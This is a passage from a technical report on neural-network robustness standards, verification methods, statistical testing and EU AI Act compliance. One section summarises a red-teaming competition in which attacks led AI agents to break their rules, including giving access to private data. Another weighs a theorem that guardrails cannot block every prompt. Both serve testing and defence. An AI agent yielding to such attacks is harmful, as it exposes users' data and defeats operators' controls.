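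Ataei's own method handles a whole attention head at once. A head is the part of a layer that weights the earlier tokens and combines information from them. The method computes an upper bound on how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction. The bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But the median time rose from 22 seconds for a head with five input tokens to 382 seconds for one with 13. At that rate, checking each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once on a 13-token text would take about 15 hours. The results would still not be a proof about GPT-2's answer, because the inputs to later heads depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

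Ataei also proves that the general problem for one head is NP-hard with just two tokens, if the token doing the reading can vary too. A list of permitted substitutions is much easier. A head outputs a weighted average of values, with weight w_j and value v_j for token j. The average exceeds a number t exactly when

w_1 × (v_1 − t) + w_2 × (v_2 − t) + ... > 0

If the reading token is fixed, each term depends on only one other token, so a program can choose the best substitute at each position separately. For ten positions with five options each, this takes 50 calculations for each t instead of one for each of the 9,765,625 combinations. If the reading token can change, the program repeats the process for each of its options. Lists of substitutes therefore suit text better than balls, both for people and for the mathematics. In a complete model, however, the shortcut no longer works because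 the layers above mix the positions again.

TinyBERT has about 14.5 million parameters and GPT-2 small about 124 million. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 70,000 times as many as TinyBERT. An assessor cannot yet expect a proof about the insurer's assistant if it runs on a model of that size.

### Voting over altered sentences

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's weights, so the network's size is less of an obstacle. For text, a program can hide random words instead of adding noise, have the model label many such copies, and choose the most common label.

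Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy keeps five at random. If an attacker replaces one word, a quarter of the copies include the replacement, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 25 percentage points. A label with 80 per cent of the vote keeps at least 55 per cent and still wins. If the attacker replaces two words, about 45 per cent of the copies include at least one of them, and the label is no longer guaranteed to win. In practice, the calculation also has to allow for sampling error in the 80 per cent.

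*CluCERT* (2025) criticises this approach because hiding words destroys grammar and meaning, which makes the certificates ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning. It proposes grouping and filtering words instead. The guarantee from hiding words can also be too broad, because it covers every replacement, including one that turns "very satisfied" into "not satisfied", where the label ought to change. As with the hairline fracture, proving that the model's output stays the same can then prove that the model makes an error.

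*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies two further obstacles for models that generate text. Smoothing is defined for classification, and it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. If the insurer's model takes two seconds to write a reply, 10,000 replies to one letter take more than five hours on a single machine. For the first obstacle, the paper proposes adding a classifier that sorts the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless, and taking the vote between those classes. The guarantee then depends on how that classifier labels the answers. For the second, the paper studies how the guarantee shrinks with fewer samples.

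### Statistical tests that carry over

Much of Part 3 applies to language models with little change. Its examples, which come from CheckList, are lists of permitted changes (typing errors, added web addresses and added positive phrases), so they need no measure of distance. The insurer can use them as they are for its sorting task. For replies, it can run its deadline check on the replies produced before and after each change.

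Paired prompts also work well. Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 letters with and without typing errors. The reply passes only for the clean version in 40 cases and only for the misspelled version in 15. The pass rate is therefore 2.5 percentage points lower with the errors, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 points. The insurer should also run the clean letters twice to estimate how many of the 55 changes would have happened without the typing errors.

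Cohen-Inger and colleagues used pairs in this way in 2025. Their method, C-BOD, rephrases the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in a way meant to keep the answers the same. Across 26 language models, performance fell by 2.15 per cent on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 20 of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) cites the analysis as evidence that high-scoring models rely on "superficial memorization of benchmark cues". The average drop is small, and some rephrased questions may be harder, but the result is still a reason to test the insurer's model on new wording as well as on a published benchmark.

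The 0.1 per cent limit on the failure rate, for zero failures in 3,000 samples, holds only if the samples are independent. If the tester writes 30 letters and makes 100 slight variations of each, the results within each group may be almost identical. In the worst case, the test gives no more information than 30 independent samples would, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures. Missing one in five raises it from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent.

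Other tools in the draft of Part 3 work poorly for language models. CLEVER relies on the slope of the output as the input changes smoothly, but text changes in discrete steps. Entropy can be high because the wording varies, even when the model isn't uncertain about the answer. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half has an entropy of one bit over its answers, although it gives the same information every time.

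### Failure rates under attack

An average over ordinary letters is also a poor guide to how a system handles a customer who is trying to make it fail. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and email. The agents ran on the frontier models of the time, and participants submitted 1.8 million attacks across 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks made an agent break its rules, for example by giving access to private data.

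That is a success rate of about 3.3 per cent per attempt, low enough to pass a test that allowed 5 per cent. But attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 29 per cent after ten attempts and 97 per cent after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and reuse what works. When Zou and colleagues tried a selection of strong attacks on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. In these tests, a model's robustness had little connection with its size or capability.

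For attacks, the insurer should set its threshold for a stated number of attempts. The draft of Part 3 calls only for the share of test instances that fail, a measure that suits typing errors much better than attackers who keep trying.

### Standards for language systems

The draft of Part 3 requires developers to measure performance with metrics suited to the task, and for language tasks it refers them to ISO/IEC 23282. That document, also a draft, covers how to measure the quality of a language system's results (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its table of contents lists automatic scores such as BLEU, protocols for human judges, and tasks from translation to generating code, but has no entry for robustness. An assessor could use the two documents together, taking the measure from 23282 and the comparison between conditions from Part 3.

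Other projects belong to a separate series, ISO/IEC 42119, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. Part 2 (2025) is a published overview. Part 7 (2025) will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find weaknesses. It is meant for all types of AI system and covers planning, attack routes and reports. Part 8 is for systems that answer written prompts with text. According to the proposal, these systems need their own approach because their output is "less bounded and predictable". ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026) is a broader proposal at an earlier stage.

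| Document | Subject | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published 3 November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second draft, at the approval stage since February 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved project since 15 April 2025 |
| TS 42119-8 | Text systems that answer prompts | Approved project, with a working draft |
| 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Enquiry draft, open for comment until 4 November 2026 |
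| 26200 | Framework for large language models | Preliminary project since 27 January 2026 |

The two most relevant projects, 42119-7 and 42119-8, are at an early stage. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the first as an approved work item, and ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the second with the same status.

The proposal for 42119-8 treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary, because a benchmark scores a system against a target fixed in advance, while red teamers look for problems nobody listed. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, excluding others such as tampering with the training data. It deliberately sets no minimum number of prompts. This keeps the standard flexible, but one insurer could test 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could conform. If neither test found a failure, the first would support a failure rate below about 6 per cent and the second a rate below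 0.06 per cent. Requiring testers to report the number of prompts and the resulting confidence limit would solve this without setting a minimum.

### Vassilev's theorem

No number of tests can cover every prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a researcher at NIST, goes further and concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and other controls an organisation uses to block requests its policy forbids.

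The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the text itself. The proof runs as follows:

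1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore have no program that short.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this fact about some forbidden prompt x.
4. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and print it. Its length would be a fixed amount plus about log2 n bits to write down n, which is less than n when n is large.
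5. So x would have a short program after all, which contradicts the proof. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

The argument has a gap because the statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not about whether the policy forbids x. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt of more than 1,000 characters. All five steps apply to this policy, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly. So the theorem alone doesn't establish that some prompt will get past every set of guardrails.

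Vassilev's argument from ambiguity is more persuasive. A question about how people break a bank's encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. People can express a forbidden request in endless ways, and a finite list of rules will probably miss some. This is a strong practical reason to expect failures, but it isn't a proof.

Rice's theorem (1953) is a closer mathematical fit. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever print a forbidden text. A filter for an ideal model that could run any program in a prompt would have exactly this problem. The filter could still be safe if it blocked everything it couldn't check, but it would also block some harmless prompts.

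Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a filter could store a complete list of the forbidden ones. The obstacle is the size of the list, not Gödel's results. One branch of the extended proof also covers the case where the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, in which case a checker that fails to prove it is working correctly.

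Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and considers whether a verifier can certify that an output complies with a policy. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, no sound verifier of the kind considered can prove the combined statement "this case complies, and no program shorter than n prints it". Chaitin had already shown that the second half is unprovable on its own. The proof doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every complex case that complies, because if a policy allows everything, a verifier can certify every case immediately.

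Vassilev and Hasan both think safeguards can still be useful. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and recommends searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails to cover them. In its 9 June announcement, NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output. For example, a self-driving car's planned route would come with evidence that the car can stop in time. This works for outputs that have a mathematical specification, but nobody has one for text such as a tactful letter.

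Neither theorem rules out a proof about a finite list of inputs. The insurer can still prove a result for a ten-word message with four substitutes per word by running every version, if it fixes how the model chooses tokens and does arithmetic so that each input always gives the same output. This works for a model of any size and would take the sorter about 27 hours at 100 messages a second.

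## The French and European research behind the standards

Arnault Ioualalen, who runs the French software company Numalis, has edited all three parts of the series, according to a Numalis web page that gives the wrong publication years for Parts 1 and 2. An editor drafts the text and incorporates comments from ISO and IEC's national members, who then vote on whether to approve it.

It is less clear who proposed the series. Numalis' *Publication of the ISO 24029-1* (2021) calls Part 1 the first AI standard "pushed by France". The Part 2 proposal that ISO/IEC put out for comment names no country or company. It argues that testing alone is "complex and uncertain" because a network's performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others. It says engineers therefore need guidance on which property to prove, how to state it and which formal method to use. Ioualalen had made a similar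 case to a French industry conference in February 2020, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen's intervention at AFNET on standardization* (2020). He is a likely source of the proposal, but this is an inference.

France takes part in ISO through AFNOR, its national standards body. The French government made trustworthy AI one of its "Grands Défis", large state-funded research challenges. According to Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), the state divided the work between a consortium called Confiance.ai, which would build tools and methods, and AFNOR, which would write a national strategy for AI standards, recruit French experts and promote standards of interest to France. ActuIA, a French AI magazine, reports that 260 organisations answered AFNOR's consultation in the summer of 2021.

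*European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (Bezombes, 2022) lists Patrick Bezombes, the chairman of AFNOR's AI committee, as vice-chair of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* lists him as a convenor in connection with Part 3.

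The testing laboratory LNE sits on the same AFNOR committee. In *Certification of processes for AI*, LNE reports more than 900 evaluations of AI systems, including language, image and robotic systems.

### From aircraft software to neural networks

French researchers had worked on proofs about software for decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in Grenoble in 1977. The subject gained practical urgency in 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because a number in its guidance software grew too large for the space reserved for it. A verifier that bounds every number in a program can rule out this kind of error.

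In 2003 Astrée, an analyser that the Cousots and their colleagues built in Paris, proved that the main flight control program of the Airbus A340 contained no such run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. For the A380, Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs from Caveat, a tool made by CEA List, a software research institute of the French atomic energy commission.

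Aviation standards eventually recognised this practice in a 2011 supplement, called ED-216 in Europe and DO-333 in the United States, which explains how manufacturers can use proof as evidence when certifying software. An analysis counts as formal under the supplement only if its method is sound, and the applicant must justify that it is. The clause of Part 2 that sets out the properties and criteria does not require this justification.

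Ioualalen comes from this tradition. His doctoral supervisor at Perpignan, Matthieu Martel, had worked at CEA on measuring rounding errors. In 2012 the two published a method that uses abstract interpretation to find more accurate versions of a formula. A formula has far too many equivalent versions to try one at a time. Ten numbers, for example, can be added in about 34 million ways. The method stores a huge number of these versions in a compact form and searches them for an accurate one.

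Ioualalen had written a thesis on "the reordering of numerical expressions", which may explain why the draft of Part 3 lists it among the effects of moving a network to new hardware. Few people would think of including this in a standard on robustness. Part 1 also fits this background, since abstract interpretation is the only proof technique with its own annex.

### DEEL and ANITI

Toulouse has two linked programmes on AI for critical systems, ANITI and DEEL. The French state selected ANITI in 2019 as one of four AI institutes that share about €75 million. DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) brings together researchers in Toulouse and Quebec with companies such as Airbus.

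DEEL's best-known software, deel-lip, builds networks that are easy to certify because of how they are made. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output can never change by more than the input does:

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖x − x'‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. If a positive score means "pass" and an input scores 0.25, every input within a distance of 0.25 also passes, so one run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate.

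To get this property, deel-lip limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For example, in the two-input network from the section on formal methods, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the final subtraction stretches them by at most √2. The whole network therefore stretches distances by at most 2, which again gives a safe radius of 0.25 around the point (1, 0.5).

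The same calculation is almost useless for an ordinary deep network, because twenty layers that each double distances give a factor of about a million, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. Developers therefore have to limit how much each layer can stretch distances during training. Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks trained this way can fit decision boundaries as complicated as those of ordinary networks, although many researchers had assumed they would be less accurate. The settings of the training loss determine how much accuracy a developer gives up for a larger radius. The certificate still covers only small changes to the input numbers, and not changes such as a person wearing a hat or data coming from a new hospital.

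In 2021, DEEL's certification group, which included engineers from Airbus, published the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. It lists the obstacles to certifying systems that use machine learning, including robustness, verifiability and specifiability (the problem of writing down what the network should do).

In the same year, Damour and colleagues, from several of the same organisations, applied this thinking to the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. They proposed a hybrid in which neural networks replace most of the original table of advice, and parts of the table remain as a safety net where the networks behave unacceptably. This is a practical way to handle the unproven boxes in the MathWorks tutorial, but it works only because a trusted table already exists.

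### Confiance.ai, CAISAR and PyRAT

Confiance.ai had a budget of €45 million over four years from 2021. Its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault, Thales, CEA and the computer science institute Inria. The programme produced a method for engineering trustworthy AI and a catalogue of software tools, which members tried on industrial cases such as Renault's automatic inspection of welds. An association, European Trustworthy AI, has since taken over the results.

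CEA List contributed some of the tools. PyRAT is a verifier based on abstract interpretation. One of the shapes it uses is the zonotope, which CEA researchers had earlier used to bound rounding errors in aircraft software. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For the two-input network with a radius of 0.2,

x1 = 1 + 0.2a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.2b

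Both units are on, so h1 is 1.5 + 0.2a + 0.2b and h2 is 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.2b. Subtracting h2 from h1 cancels a and leaves y = 1 + 0.4b, which is never below 0.6. When a ReLU is undecided, the verifier adds a new unknown for the error. At a radius of 0.3, this method gives y ≥ 0.35, the same lower bound as the triangle method. PyRAT came second in the 2024 verification competition.

CAISAR, also from CEA List, is a platform that lets an engineer write a property once and translates it for PyRAT, Marabou and other verifiers. If one tool reports "proved" and another finds a counterexample, the disagreement indicates a bug. Agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, but not proof, because two tools can share a wrong assumption about arithmetic.

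### Aviation after 2019

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, published its first AI roadmap in 2020. The usual assurance process traces requirements down to lines of code. EASA's guidance for machine learning replaces part of that process with "learning assurance", which also covers the data and the training.

EASA examined formal methods in a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The test case was a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The properties required of the network included stability and monotonicity. For example, its estimate had to fall as signs of damage grew. The report identifies several steps of learning assurance where proofs could supply evidence, but scale remains a limitation, as in Part 2.

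From 2022 to 2024, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis studied data quality, generalisation and robustness in a second EASA project, MLEAP. According to slides from Numalis, the project aimed to test whether EASA's guideline is applicable to AI in avionics. Two of the organisations that advised the aviation regulator through MLEAP have also worked on ISO/IEC standards.

EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart, SAE, formed a joint industry group in 2019. In 2021 the group published a statement of the gaps in how existing aviation standards cover machine learning. It then set out to write a process standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its own proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

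### Which links are on record

These programmes share people, employers and ideas with the ISO/IEC series, but the evidence that they shaped its contents is mostly thin.

| Organisation | On record | Plausible only |
|---|---|---|
| Numalis | Ioualalen edited all three parts | His research led to the passage on reordering expressions |
| Inria and Thales | The draft of Part 3 cites a paper by their researchers | Confiance.ai brought the paper to the committee's attention |
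| LNE | It sits on AFNOR's AI committee | Its evaluation campaigns shaped the clause on empirical methods |
| CEA List | It belongs to the same research tradition as Ioualalen | Its tools influenced the text on abstract interpretation |
| DEEL and ANITI | They work on the same problems | Their members influenced the text through AFNOR |

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset (second row), is the clearest link between French research and a particular clause, the one on statistical reliability engineering. It is the only French work among the ten research papers in the draft's bibliography. None of the ten comes from Numalis, CEA List or DEEL.

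Confiance.ai can't have been a source for Part 1, because the programme began in 2021 and ISO/IEC published Part 1 in March of that year.

### Authors with something to sell

Numalis sells Saimple, a program that analyses the robustness and explainability of neural networks. A Numalis brochure presents Saimple alongside the ISO/IEC series and describes the company as "in charge of the topic of neural network robustness" in the ISO/IEC subcommittee. The company's website recommends Saimple for complying with standards, particularly those with robustness requirements. LNE also has a commercial interest, because it sells certification of AI development processes, with follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months.

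The published evidence doesn't support the worry that an editor could write requirements that only the editor's product meets. Part 2 names methods developed by other groups, such as CROWN and Fast-Lin, and lets the assessor choose. Numalis's sales argument is that organisational measures alone can't deliver robustness, but the draft of Part 3 allows either technical or organisational measures, such as handing control to an operator.

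A good reply to the objection is that few other people could do the work. A committee that excluded everyone with a commercial interest would lose many of the people who have built a verifier. After workshops in 2022 and 2023, AFNOR and Hub France IA rated the knowledge of standards among companies that use AI as nil. Suppliers knew more, but complained about the cost of buying and applying standards. The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 cost 361 Swiss francs together, so for a small company the main expense is likely to be staff time. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is an open call for experts on robustness to join JTC 21.

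But scarce expertise makes the conflict of interest harder to detect. A committee with few specialists can spot a clause that names one company's product more easily than a missing requirement. Vendors have little reason to propose requirements that they prove their own tools sound, report undecided cases or supply certificates that a rival's program can check. Part 2's clause on properties requires none of these. There is no evidence that anyone left them out on purpose, and the research was less mature when ISO/IEC drafted the text. Still, aircraft manufacturers had accepted a soundness requirement twelve years earlier. ISO/IEC could reduce the problem by publishing editors' commercial interests and asking aviation authorities or academic competition organisers to review what the standard requires of tools.

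### European adoption

CEN approved Part 1 on 17 December 2023 and published it unchanged as CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023. It remains a technical report, so adoption added no requirements.

Europe has not adopted Part 2, although it seems to have planned to. In July 2022 Britain's standards body circulated the draft under the title "Draft BS EN ISO/IEC 24029-2", where "EN" indicates a European standard. A European project record for ISO/IEC's text shows a preliminary stage dated 10 January 2023, and a copy of the record from December 2024 shows no later progress. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues described Part 1 as the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted.

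There is no sign of a change since then. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet issued in Luxembourg in July 2026, lists no European version of Part 2. This is weak evidence, because the sheet covers only major standards and also omits the European version of Part 1.

JTC 21 has meanwhile chosen to write its own text. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reports that the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing specifically European needs. The trustworthiness standard has several parts, and robustness has moved between them. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page announced a part covering both accuracy and robustness, numbered 18229-2. By July 2026, 18229-2 was the part on transparency, and on 4 August 2026 DIN registered a separate project for robustness, EN 18229-5.

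Ioualalen is also helping to write the European framework, and Numalis expects the framework's robustness requirements to "heavily rely" on the ISO/IEC series. In that case, parts of the series could reach European developers through EN 18229-5 even if CEN never adopts Part 2.

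## What an assessor may claim: thresholds, evidence and conformity

Whichever standard a European developer follows, the assessment must end with a statement about the network. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC bases that statement on a threshold, the limit that separates a pass from a fail.

### The threshold rule

For performance drops, targeted tests and failure probabilities, the organisation sets a threshold before the assessment. If the result is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property".

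ISO/IEC gives no numerical thresholds. The organisation has to base its threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, and on existing knowledge and good practice, and justify the choice in its documentation. If it sets no threshold at inception, it has to set one during design and development, considering the system's baseline performance. This is reasonable, since a loss of 3 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing the starting level. But a developer who has already seen the network perform well in poor lighting can choose a limit that it will easily meet, and still truthfully claim to have set the limit before the test.

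The words "along that property" limit the verdict to the property tested. A face detector that passes a test in dim light counts as robust to dim light, but the result doesn't show whether it is robust to hats. "Shall", however, leaves the assessor no discretion. If the limit is 3 points and the measured drop is 2.9, the assessor must call the detector robust, even if the test was so small that the figure could easily have been 5. The passages on thresholds don't require a confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the measurement reasonably well. ISO/IEC mentions such intervals only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data.

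### One test, two verdicts

Suppose a tuberculosis detector examines 1,000 X-rays of tuberculosis patients taken on the machine that produced its training images, and 1,000 more taken on a new machine. It detects 900 cases in the first set and 872 in the second, so recall drops by 2.8 percentage points.

A large hospital has set a threshold of 3 points because its own radiologists differ from one another by about that much. A small clinic has set 2 points because it has no radiologist to catch the cases that the detector misses. On the same data, the detector counts as robust at the hospital but not at the clinic. Both reasons are sound and the draft allows either, so a report that gives only the verdict omits the most important fact, the threshold.

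Sampling error also makes the hospital's verdict doubtful. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 5.6 points, so the data are consistent with no loss on the new machine and with a loss of almost twice the 3-point limit. If the true drop were 4 points, the detector would still pass about one test in four. If the true drop were 2 points, the detector would wrongly fail about one test in four.

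Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to inspect goods in batches, choosing the number of items to inspect so that the risk of accepting a bad batch and the risk of rejecting a good one both stay below agreed limits. ISO's draft technical report *Sampling-based conformity assessment* covers a version that also uses prior information, and extends it to AI classifiers by treating each classification as a unit of production.

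A simple improvement to the draft's rule would be to compare the threshold with the whole confidence interval. The detector would pass if the interval lay below the threshold and fail if it lay above. If the interval included the threshold, as it does here for both the hospital and the clinic, the result would be inconclusive. The draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2022) already includes an inconclusive result among the three possible outcomes of a formal method.

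This would require far more data in close cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true drop is below 3 points when the measured drop is 2.8, the hospital would need about 136,000 X-rays from each machine. For a measured drop of 1 point, about 1,300 would be enough. Developers would therefore have a good reason to aim well below the limit.

### Claims that the evidence supports

An assessor can prevent most misunderstandings by stating the conditions in the claim. The example claims below are invented, but each matches a kind of evidence the series covers.

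| Evidence | A claim it supports | A stronger claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Local proof | On 1,320 of 2,000 randomly chosen test X-rays, the label is correct and stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 2/255 | The detector is robust to small changes in X-rays |
| Global proof | For every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching | Aircraft that follow the network's advice will not collide |
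| Performance drop | Recall on 1,000 X-rays from make B was 2.8 points lower than on 1,000 from make A, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 5.6 points | The detector works equally well on other makes |
| Failure probability | With 95 per cent confidence, uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel changes the label of this X-ray less than once in 1,000 draws | No noise of this size changes the label |

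The assessor chose the X-rays at random, so the local proofs also support an estimate that a proof would succeed on 64 to 68 per cent of X-rays from the same source, but they guarantee nothing about the next patient's X-ray.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in its robustness guide that developers can get round this drawback by making local tests as extensive as possible. More tests help to find weak spots, as AESIA points out, but even proofs for small balls around a million images would not cover the inputs between those balls.

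The global proof covers its whole domain, but it concerns only the advice. Two aircraft could still collide if a sensor reported the wrong distance or a pilot reacted too late. The failure probability applies only to random draws. The claim allows one failure in 10,000 draws, which may be all an attacker needs.

Each claim is complete only if it also names six things:

| | In a proof | In a statistical result |
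|---|---|---|
| Domain | The range of every input, or the list of images used | The source of the data, its dates and how the assessor selected it |
| Perturbation | The norm and the largest change, or a formula | The distribution of the changes, or the condition that differs between the datasets |
| Method | The kind of proof, and how many cases it left undecided | The measure, the number of samples and the confidence interval |
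| Tool | The verifier, its version, its arithmetic and its time limit | Any program that selected, created or altered the data |
| Threshold | The output required, such as an unchanged label | The limit, the reason for it and the date on which the organisation set it |
| Network version | The exact file, and the number format in which it runs | The exact file, and the hardware used in the test |

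The draft of Part 3 requires developers to document the domain, the threshold and the tools that prepared the data, but it doesn't expressly require them to identify the version of the network they tested. A checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single weight, would be enough to identify the file. AESIA is stricter than ISO/IEC about hardware and wants developers to validate robustness on equipment that exactly replicates the final system's computing capacity.

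### Certification and use

In certification, an independent third party confirms that a product, person or process meets certain requirements (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*). There is no public sign that anyone has issued a certificate against the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Part 1 contains no requirements to certify against, and Part 3 is still a draft.

A certificate of conformity with Part 2 could easily mislead. Part 2 is a methodology, so conformity means that the assessor defined the domain, the outputs and the property as the standard requires, not that the network passed. A verifier could refute the property on every X-ray in the test set and the assessment would still conform. "Assessed in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-2" therefore describes the assessor's work, and a buyer has to ask for the result separately.

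Existing certification schemes mostly avoid assessing how robust a particular network is. The testing laboratory LNE certifies companies' processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI, and deliberately sets no requirements for what the AI does. LNE also tests individual systems, and describes itself as the only organisation in France to offer both testing and certification of AI. Winter and colleagues, from the Austrian certification company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, wrote a catalogue of requirements in 2021. They restricted it to systems that learn from labelled examples, which industry already used heavily, and to low-risk uses, where they saw the most urgent industrial need. They also thought that certification was still some time away for certain high-risk uses, such as fully autonomous robots that share a workspace with people.

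Standards bodies are now working on the general rules. The July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité lists two unfinished projects, ISO/IEC 42007 on how to develop certification schemes for AI systems and prEN 18285 on conformity assessment in Europe. A published standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, which is how it organises its work on AI, rather than the AI itself.

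The clearest documented use of the series is in AESIA's guide, which came out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision and isn't legally binding. AESIA adopts the four properties from Part 2 and the six steps from Part 1, and also applies the properties to other kinds of AI, such as decision trees.

AESIA's worked examples show how much a term's meaning can shift in use. In one, a system detects false complaints, and its most serious error is to dismiss a true one. The developer replaces 5 per cent of the words in each test complaint with random Spanish words and studies how the output changes. In a 200-word complaint that is ten words, and if one of the words replaced is "not" or the name of the stolen object, the right answer may change too. AESIA gives no limit on how many labels may change.

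The same example includes what AESIA calls an incomplete formal method. The developer builds a function that uses word frequency to sort a control group of complaints correctly, then compares its answers with those of the AI system. This compares two classifiers that could both be wrong, and it proves nothing about untested complaints. A provider that followed the guide could still report having used formal verification. A claim that names the method is of little use unless the assessor also describes what was done.

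### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

For companies in Europe, the most important claim is that a system complies with the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an appropriate level, and to stay that way for their whole life cycle. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no metric or threshold itself. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness for which the provider tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

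The series would help a provider with only part of Article 15:

| Requirement in Article 15 | Closest material in the series | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate level of robustness throughout the life cycle | Thresholds and regular retesting in the draft of Part 3 | A way to decide which level is appropriate |
| Resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment | Tests and proofs with altered inputs | Backup plans, and most hardware faults |
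| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Tests on both old and new data | A check on whether the system's own biased outputs return as inputs |
| Resilience to attacks | Proofs over a region, and a short clause on adversarial robustness | Tampering with training data, and theft of confidential information |

Article 15 of the law lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas the draft of Part 3 treats resistance to them as a form of in-domain robustness. A provider may therefore need to include the same test results in two sets of documents, especially as the European committee JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on cybersecurity.

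The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give providers more time. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The tuberculosis detector would probably fall under the later date.

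The Commission left the technical detail to standardisation request M/593, which CEN and CENELEC accepted in May 2023. Robustness is the seventh item on the request's list, as StandICT.eu notes in its call for experts. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that the provider meets the matching legal requirement. No part of the ISO/IEC series creates this presumption. The European version of Part 1 is a technical report without requirements, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard.

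The European standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. DIN gives the start date of the separate robustness project as 4 August 2026, fifteen months after that deadline. This leaves little time before the first legal date.

### The case against general standards

Tamponi and colleagues argue that such standards will fail if they stay general. The relevant perturbations, tests and thresholds depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. A single standard for all sectors therefore leaves these choices to the provider, who may make them arbitrarily and comply only superficially.

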